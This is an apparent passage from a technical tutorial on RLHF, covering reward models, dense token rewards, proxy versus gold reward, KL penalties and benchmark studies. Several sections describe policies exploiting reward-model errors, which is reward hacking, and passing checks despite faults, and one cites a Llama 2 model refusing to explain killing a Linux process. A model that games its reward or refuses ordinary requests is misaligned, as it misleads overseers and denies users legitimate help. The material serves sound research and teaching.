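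A third finding concerned why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training, even as the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the average implied score of the reference policy's answers has to fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy. This explanation applies equally well to whole answers, so it doesn't favour the token-level view.

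### Bandit or MDP?

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues see simplicity as the main appeal of the bandit description. With no dynamics to explore, researchers can use simpler methods such as DPO. But the token-level MDP shares this advantage, because its transitions are known. Kaufmann and colleagues also identify a drawback. In control problems, RLHF usually treats a trajectory's reward as a sum over steps, so the reward model can learn to divide credit among them. A reward model that scores only whole answers can't do this directly.

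Cai favours the bandit description more strongly. His argument is close to the claim that reinforcement learning on language models isn't really reinforcement learning. Because training draws each prompt independently, he considers a full completion "more appropriate to be viewed as a single action". In a full reinforcement learning problem, a policy has to reach states from which it can earn high rewards, and Cai thinks RLHF has no such requirement. He is right that an answer doesn't affect the next prompt, but tokens within an answer do affect what comes next. For example, "very" leads to a state worth 3 and "too" to one worth 0.75.

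Zhong and colleagues take the opposite side. They argue that token rewards let a model learn from fewer samples, and they support this with a theoretical comparison. Suppose the vocabulary has *A* tokens, answers have *H* tokens, and the reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability that a strong model gives it. The learner has to find the strong model's most probable answer. If it receives only the total reward for each attempt, it may have to try all $A^H$ answers. If it receives the reward for every token, it needs at most

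$$A^{\min(\xi + 1,\, H)}$$

attempts, where $\xi$ is a number such that the strong model gives at least one answer a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more. With *A* = 10, *H* = 20 and $\xi$ = 3, the numbers are 10^20 and 10^4.

The learner tries fewer answers because it can discard whole branches of the tree. The token rewards show where an answer's running probability drops below $A^{-\xi}$. No answer that starts with the same tokens up to that point can be the best, so the learner never has to try another one.

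The two learners in this proof differ in the information they receive as well as in their formulation, since one gets 20 numbers per attempt and the other gets one. A learner that treated the answer as a single action could use the same 20 numbers to rule out the same answers. The proof's setting also differs from RLHF, where nobody supplies correct token rewards and the policy starts from a pretrained model instead of searching all possible texts. Zhong and colleagues prove a second theorem about learning token rewards from comparisons of whole answers, assuming that rewards are a linear function of known features. It guarantees that their method approaches the best policy as the data grow, but it doesn't compare the method with learning from whole-answer rewards.

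### Testing Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues' practical algorithm, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO. It then uses that model's token terms as rewards for PPO and adds a small reward model's score at the end of each answer. Starting from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, RTO did better than PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. It also matched PPO on AlpacaEval 2 with about an eighth of the data.

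Experiments with three variants help explain the gain. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Where the reward arrives | Total reward for an answer | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Last token | Score from an 8B reward model | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | Last token | Same as RTO | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | End of each sentence | Same as RTO | 23.77 | 19.0 |
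| RTO | Every token | DPO terms plus score from a 1B reward model | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | Every token | Score from the 1B reward model | 27.52 | 19.2 |

DDPO and RTO give each answer the same total reward, so by the equivalence argument they have the same objective. Yet RTO did much better, so the placement of the reward mattered. RS-PPO keeps the DPO rewards on individual tokens but subtracts their total at the last token, so they don't change an answer's overall score. It did about as well as RTO, so the gain doesn't depend on DPO evaluating whole answers better.

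The token-level formulation alone can't explain the gain either, because ordinary PPO and DDPO already treat each token as a step. RTO adds a separately trained model's estimate of which tokens helped. That model learned from human comparisons of whole answers, so RTO needs no token-level labels, but the estimates give PPO information it would otherwise have to infer from final scores. The token-level formulation allows this information to be added as rewards for individual tokens. If PPO could estimate the value of unfinished text perfectly, these extra rewards would add no information.

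### Dense rewards since 2025

*Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) notes that some later methods collect finer feedback, such as human judgements of individual sentences, but that more infer token rewards from preferences between whole responses, without token-level labels.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, divided a reward model's score among tokens with SHAP and LIME, two techniques that estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. They measured how often each trained model beat the supervised model it started from. With the reward on the last token, the win rates were 48.7% on a dataset of helpful conversations and 57.6% on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. SHAP alone raised the first rate to 54.0% but lowered the second to 53.8%. A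 tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME reached 56.3% and 64.8%, but adding a third source of token scores reduced the rates to 51.0% and 59.6%. Choosing each mixture took 25 trial runs, and training continued from the best run, so extra training may account for some of the improvement.

Koo and colleagues argue that their division of the score leaves the best policy unchanged. The totals do stay the same, but the methods divide the score using the whole answer, so a token's reward can depend on later tokens. If a method splits each soup score equally between the two words, "good" receives 2 of the 4 points for "very good", and "hot" receives 1 of the 2 points for "very hot". PPO's update for the second word leaves out earlier rewards, which is correct only if the second word can't affect them. The update therefore uses a difference of 1 between "good" and "hot" instead of the true difference of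 2. RTO avoids this problem because its reward for each token depends only on that token and the text before it.

Several other methods divide up an existing score:

- SCAR, which *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes, uses Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.
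- RED trains a small linear model on a reward model's internal representations to predict what each token adds to the score. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), it improves PPO training compared with giving every token equal credit.
- *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence, while the reward model stays fixed. The token rewards add up to the sentence's reward in theory, but the implementation adjusts and clips PPO's training signal, so the match may not be exact.

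*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses information beyond the score to assign rewards to tokens. Its method, MRTPO, is for training with several rewards at once, where credit from other rewards can offset the penalty for an error. For each reward, MRTPO runs the finished response through the model twice, with and without the information that the reward's automatic checker used. It then places that reward mainly on the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs. In one example, the penalties for execution errors fall mainly on the database columns that the response selected, and the credit for correct formatting falls on the formatting tags.

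## A learned reward model in place of the environment's reward

Most methods for dense rewards spread an existing score over the tokens of an answer. Unlike CartPole's reward, which is a fixed rule, that score is an estimate a network learned from people's choices. Training therefore also pushes the policy towards answers that score well only because the estimate is wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

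Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt and two completions, one of which a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

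The data don't show why the person preferred one completion over the other. The person may have cared about the correct name, the caution or the extra detail, and only many other comparisons can separate these explanations.

To turn choices into scores, RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every completion has a score and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

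$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x, y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x, y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". With equal scores, the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 3 to 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the preferred completion and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

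$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer, which the person preferred, a score of 0.4 and the Zuma answer 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. A gradient step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected score, each in proportion to 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If each score moves by 0.69, the scores become 1.09 and 0.51. The predicted probability rises to 0.64, the loss falls to 0.44, and the next step is proportional to only 0.36. In practice, training changes the network's parameters instead of the scores, so one comparison also shifts the scores of similar answers.

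The loss depends on which answer people chose but not on how strongly they preferred it. If seven people out of ten choose the first answer, the loss is lowest when that answer's reward is higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If all ten choose it, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, even if everyone thought the two answers were nearly equal. Lambert describes how Meta's Llama 2 team tried to fix this by asking people how much better the preferred answer was and using the ratings as a margin in the loss. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin because it brought diminishing improvements.

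The reward model is usually a language model with a scalar head in place of the layer that produces the logits. The scalar head is a small layer that turns the network's representation of the last token into a single number. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the head takes a weighted sum of them. Developers normally train the whole network. If they trained only the weights in this sum, the fit would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two completions' representations.

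Each InstructGPT ranking covers four to nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs into the dataset separately, the reward model overfitted because pairs from the same prompt have much in common, so they put all pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

### What a learned reward changes

In standard reinforcement learning, the designer of an agent takes the reward as given. In RLHF, developers shape the reward by choosing whose judgements to collect, what instructions to give those people and which answers to show them, and they can revise it later. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, describes an outer loop in which developers release a model, gather data from its users and retrain the reward model. The paper cites OpenAI's John Schulman on using this loop to make ChatGPT less evasive and wordy.

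A learned reward is also cheap to use because it needs no further human judgements. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more. At that price, having people judge the two million completions in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs would cost around two million dollars.

But the reward model normally stays frozen during reinforcement learning, while the policy changes. The reward model learned from completions that earlier policies wrote, and the new policy gradually writes different ones. Researchers call the score that training maximises the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for the gold reward. If $e(x, y)$ is the reward model's error on a completion, then

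$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) = J_{\text{gold}}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[e(x, y)\right]$$

A policy can therefore raise the objective in two ways: by giving better answers, or by giving answers whose scores are too high.

We can see both in the earlier example with completions A, B and C, whose proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the reward model overrates C by 1.5.

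| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Partly trained | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training first improves the answers and then makes them slightly worse, while the proxy reward rises throughout. *Always B* would be the best policy, but it has a lower proxy reward than the partly trained one.

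The reward model's accuracy also falls, although the model hasn't changed. It ranks B and C in the wrong order and the other two pairs correctly. If we draw pairs of different answers from the reference policy, it ranks 81% of them correctly, because C is rare. If we draw them from the partly trained policy, it ranks 52% correctly. A test on the original data would miss this decline. In a real training run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's proxy rating likewise kept rising while its gold rating fell.

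### The constant that comparisons leave open

Even with unlimited comparisons and no errors, people's choices would not fully determine the reward. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt, and add it to every score:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

Both completions in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels from their difference. The Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same, and so does the loss. No other change to the scores has this property. If $r$ and $r'$ predict the same probability for every pair, the differences between scores must be equal, because σ is strictly increasing:

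$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

Rearranging gives $r'(x, y_1) - r(x, y_1) = r'(x, y_2) - r(x, y_2)$, so the two reward functions differ by the same amount for every completion of a prompt. Comparisons therefore determine $r(x, y)$ only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

In a one-step problem, this does no harm. The objective under $r'$ is

$$J'(\pi) = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[r(x, y) + c(x)\big] = J(\pi) + \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\, c(x)$$

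because the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ add up to 1 for each prompt. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy gains the same amount and the best one stays the best. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't change this, since it doesn't involve the reward. We could add 100 to the score of every poem and nothing to the score of any program, and the ideal policy would be the same.

Because of the constant, an average score of 3 on poems and 1 on programs is no evidence that a model writes better poems than programs. Liu, Shi and Sun advise either fixing the scale by a convention or reading the scores only as comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues chose a convention for InstructGPT, shifting all scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

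The proof relies on the policy having no influence over which prompts it receives. In CartPole, the agent's actions determine how many rewards it collects, so subtracting a constant from every reward can reverse its goal. The agent normally receives 1 per step, so it tries to keep the pole up. If we subtract 2 from every reward, it receives −1 per step, and its best plan is to end the episode as soon as possible.

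Constants that vary between states can mislead a policy even when the number of steps is fixed. They add the following to the return:

$$c(s_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1) + \gamma^2 c(s_2) + \cdots$$

Only the first term is beyond the policy's control. Suppose a user asks for help with a broken app, and the model will reply twice. If it starts with a general fix, that reply earns a reward of 1, and its best second reply also earns 1. If it starts by asking which version the user has, that reply earns 0.5, but a precise answer then earns 2. Without discounting, the totals are 2 and 2.5, so asking is better.

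Now suppose that people compared only replies to the same message, so they never compared a second reply that follows the general fix with one that follows the question. A reward model that adds 3 to every reply that follows the general fix would fit their choices equally well, but the totals would be 5 for the general fix and 2.5 for the question. The general fix would then look better, so the same comparisons can support opposite policies.

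Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same message avoids this problem, because the unknown constant then depends only on the first message, which the policy can't affect. Treating each token as a step doesn't cause the problem in ordinary RLHF either, because people still compare whole answers to a single prompt.

### Objective mismatch

A developer can track how accurately the reward model predicts people's choices, how much reward the policy earns in training, and how good the final model is. Lambert and Calandra argue that people too readily assume these three measures rise together. They call the problem objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to plan. In that setting, the most accurate predictions overall don't always lead to the best task performance.

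The mismatch can arise between any two of the three. The policy may earn a high reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, as in the example with A, B and C. The reward model may agree with its labellers but reflect the wrong goal if their prompts and instructions differ from what users want. The policy may also lose abilities that the reward never measured. Lambert and Calandra consider the first mismatch the most practical to work on. They warn that developers often treat a rising reward as proof of progress and use extra compute to search for runs in which it rises steadily.

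One example in *The Alignment Ceiling*, a position paper with no measurements of its own, is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently confusing a computer program with a living being. An overly strong reward for caution would explain this, but the example doesn't show which part of the training was at fault.

Lambert and Calandra report that reward models usually reach at most 60–75% accuracy on comparisons held back from training. This accuracy is hard to interpret because people disagree about which answer is better. If seven out of ten people prefer the first of two answers to every prompt, even a perfect model of their preferences can predict only 70% of individual choices. A reward model with 70% accuracy may be close to the best possible accuracy, or it may make serious errors on easier pairs.

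### How well benchmarks predict training results

Reward-model benchmarks reduce this ambiguity by using answers whose relative quality is clearer. RewardBench (2024) measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Researchers have since built many others, including the benchmarks for mathematics, long documents and answers about images listed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

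*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Some tasks set precise conditions, such as answering without the letter "u". Others have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and test whether a reward model scores all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

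Malik and colleagues then tested whether these benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in use. They began with best-of-n sampling, which draws several completions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model generated 16 completions for each prompt in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected one. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly with the quality of its selections (r = 0.87).

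Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model with PPO, using each of 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so this comparison would not show whether a policy later got worse.

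A few reward models with high benchmark scores produced poor policies when used for training. These reward models either started from a different model than the policy did, such as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with other benchmarks. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, rather than using the high-scoring model directly.

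The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-n sampling always draws completions from the same policy, while PPO moves the policy towards completions the reward model overrates. A benchmark's answers are fixed, so it can't test the reward model on the new completions the policy learns to produce.

Later work suggests that a benchmark's content matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17 reward models, training policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark.

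*R-Align* (2026) examined generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of producing only a number. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, their accuracy correlated weakly with the quality of the policies they trained (r = 0.37). A score that also checked whether the reasons for each verdict were sound correlated much better (r = 0.95). However, the reward models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and almost any measure predicts poorly over such a narrow range. *R-Align* also proposed the stricter score itself. Similarly, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own test of individual users' preferences predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. Independent comparisons would make both claims more convincing.

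Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, which found that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers to one prompt also affects training. The unknown constant helps explain why, since a reward model that gives every answer to a prompt the same score only adds a per-prompt constant, which can't move the policy.

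### Verifiable rewards

For some prompts, developers can replace the learned score with a check such as an answer key or a test suite. The simplest verifiable reward is

$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The problem is still one-step, and the objective becomes the probability that the policy's answer to a randomly drawn prompt passes. The reward also has a fixed zero, with no unknown constant, so developers can compare pass rates between prompts.

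DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 gives two reasons for using such rules instead of neural reward models in reasoning training. Its researchers had found that policies can exploit a neural reward model during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to prevent this would take more computing power and complicate the process. Both problems grow in longer runs, because the policy can move further from the completions the reward model was trained on. An answer key doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. DeepSeek still used learned reward models in R1's final stage, for general requests that no program could check.

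The decision also covered networks trained to predict correctness. An outcome reward model, for example, is trained on solutions marked right or wrong and estimates the probability that a new solution is right. It can score solutions to problems that have no answer key, but its estimates still contain errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

A pass-or-fail check can give too little information. Many training methods compare a group of answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from a group if every answer passes or every answer fails. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail about 92% of the time.

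*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) deals with this by giving partial credit. Its reward is the share of newly requested features that work, multiplied by 1 if the program still passes every test of its existing behaviour and by 0 otherwise. A solution that adds 3 of 12 requested features without breaking anything gets 0.25, but one that adds all 12 gets 0 if it fails any of those tests. These tasks involve many actions before the check, so they aren't strictly one-step problems, but the same reward would work for a program written in a single reply.

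A verifiable reward removes the errors of a learned score, but it can still differ from what people want because it depends only on what is checked. A solution with faulty reasoning can still match the answer key if it happens to reach the right number, and a program can pass a test suite despite faults in behaviour the tests don't cover.

### Rubrics and model judges

Most requests have no answer key, and for these developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. According to Lambert, a judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent, while a human's costs a dollar or more. In Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example, Anthropic showed a model two answers and a written principle and asked which answer was better. It then trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way.

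Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while preference data from language models have low noise and high bias. For example, researchers have found that language models tend to rate their own answers higher than those of other models. Noise partly averages out when a reward model learns from many comparisons, but a consistent bias remains and gives the policy a reliable way to raise its score.

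A rubric makes the judge's task more specific by listing criteria for a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and adds looser principles such as clear organisation and engaging language. Another method uses 7 to 20 criteria for each science question, with weights of up to 5 for important points and negative weights for common mistakes. A model usually writes the rubrics, and a judge checks each answer against them. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two could earn 8 out of 10.

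The result lies between a verifiable reward and a learned score. A program could count the artefacts, but deciding whether the language is engaging takes judgement. According to Lambert, the method was established by 2026 as a way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

The most accurate judge isn't always the best one to train with. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges of different sizes on science questions. A judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers, but in training it gave nearly the same score to all four answers in each group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters separated the answers more clearly and trained the best policy in the comparison. The evidence is limited, since the researchers inspected eight groups per judge and tested the policies on 100 prompts,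 but it agrees with the finding on variance. The researchers recommend choosing a judge by how well the policy it trains performs.

Rubric training can also go wrong without any sign that the policy is exploiting the judge. In an *Autorubric* (2026) experiment with 321 training prompts, the average rubric score on validation prompts peaked at 0.795 after 25 steps and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth, whereas a policy exploiting the rubric would normally keep scoring high in training. The policy's choices became less varied as the scores fell, so unstable training on a small dataset is a more likely cause, though the experiment can't rule out a flawed reward.

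## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

A policy can maximise its reward by always giving the same highest-scoring answer to a prompt, whether the reward comes from a learned model, a rubric or an answer key. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The one-step problem with this penalty has an exact solution, which is the basis for DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on human comparisons.

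### What maximising the reward alone would do

A policy's expected reward on a prompt is the average of its completions' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring completion. In the example with completions A, B and C, which score 0, 1 and 2, the best policy always produces C. If two completions tied for the top score, the expected reward would be the same however the policy divided its probability between them.

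Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse and attribute it to the objective itself. Even if the reward were perfect and the policy had tried every possible text in training, the best policy would give the same response to everyone who sent the same request. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training of this kind made text less fluent or less varied. They argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as summarisation, where a single best answer might seem enough, because it also shows how uncertain the model is, and because a model's single most probable output is often poor.

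The penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the completions on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the completions it generates.

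The penalty works like a charge on each completion, since the objective is the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is 0.69β for a completion that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference policy, and about 13β for one whose probability has risen from one in a million to one half. As training makes a high-scoring completion more likely, its penalty grows, so its reward minus the penalty falls.

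### Solving for the best policy

We can solve the penalised problem exactly for a single prompt. Its part of the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\Big[r(x, y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reward equals $\beta \log \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$, so the three terms in the brackets combine into a single logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)}$$

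This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum. Dividing each term by it gives a proper probability distribution:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for the prompt becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

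The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each completion's probability under the starting model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the completion's reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The solution is this simple because the problem has one step. $Z(x)$ involves only the prompt's own completions and their scores. If a completion affected the next prompt, the exponent would also have to include the value of what follows. That value depends on the policy's later behavior, so we would have to solve for all the states together. The token-level view has this structure, and its value $V^*(x)$ at the start of a completion equals $\beta \log Z(x)$.

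The solution is hard to apply in practice. It assumes that the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts. It also requires computing $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible text. However, $Z(x)$ cancels from the ratio of any two completions' probabilities. At β = 0.1, a 1-point lead in reward multiplies that ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

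### The three completions under different penalties

At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$:

$$0.5 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad 0.3 \times 2.718 = 0.815, \qquad 0.2 \times 7.389 = 1.478$$

Dividing these numbers by their sum, 2.793, gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With these probabilities, subtracting each completion's penalty from its reward leaves the same value, 1.03, so the policy can't gain by moving probability from one completion to another.

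The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. The gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.2, so C is a worse answer here than in the earlier version of the example, where its gold reward was 0.5.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
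| β = 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.001, 0.027, 0.972 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 1.47 |
| No penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

As β decreases, the proxy reward keeps rising. The gold reward peaks at about 0.40, near β = 1.25, and falls below its starting value by β = 0.5. It rises at first because probability moves away from A, the worst answer by the gold reward, and later falls because probability moves from B to C.

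The penalty limits the effect of the reward model's mistake but can't correct it. B is 1.5 times as likely as C under the reference policy, and every value of β lowers that ratio because C has the higher score. So no value of β brings the policy near the gold reward of 1 that it would earn by always answering B.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised problem has exactly one best policy, which gives a nonzero probability to every completion that the reference policy could produce. This guarantee is weak in practice, because at β = 0.25 the policy gives A a probability of only 0.0008 and a user would almost always see C. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only counteracts collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome,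 so that each outcome's probability under the policy becomes proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities would be 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a value that works with one reward model may be far too small for another. With the same β, the policy also tends to move further from the starting model on prompts where the answers' scores are more spread out.

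Developers can limit the divergence instead of penalising it. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF training as a study of how to use a "KL budget". In the example, maximising the proxy reward with a budget of 0.32 nats gives the same policy as setting β = 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a budget the preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 nats more. The model assumes that comparisons carry no information about responses that nobody compared. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the exact budget may differ.

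### Reading the solution as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret RLHF training as updating a language model on the evidence that its text is good.

To make this precise, they introduce a yes-or-no variable $O$, where $O = 1$ means that the requirement behind the reward is met. For β = 1 and rewards that are never positive, they define

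$$P(O = 1 \mid x, y) = \exp(r(x, y))$$

For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, $\pi^*$ is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

We can apply this to A, B and C by subtracting 2 from each score, which doesn't change the best policy. The scores become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.068, 0.110 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.378, gives a posterior of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the same as in the table.

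Training can then count as variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is too complicated to compute. For any policy,

$$\log P(O = 1 \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective for one prompt with β = 1. The two sides differ by the divergence from $\pi$ to the posterior, so raising the objective brings $\pi$ closer to the posterior.

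On this reading, the penalty is more than a precaution, because it supplies the problem's prior. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, one could sample from the posterior exactly, without any training, by drawing answers from the reference policy and keeping each with a probability equal to its likelihood. For A, B and C, this would keep 38% of the draws. A bad result can therefore come from a wrong target or from training that failed to reach it.

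But the Bayesian form doesn't make the reward accurate. The likelihood is only an exponentiated score, and the formula doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward model. In the table, the "posterior" at β = 0.25 gives C a probability of 97%, even though C is a poor answer. The Bayesian interpretation also doesn't determine β, which controls how strongly the reward counts as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings and doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

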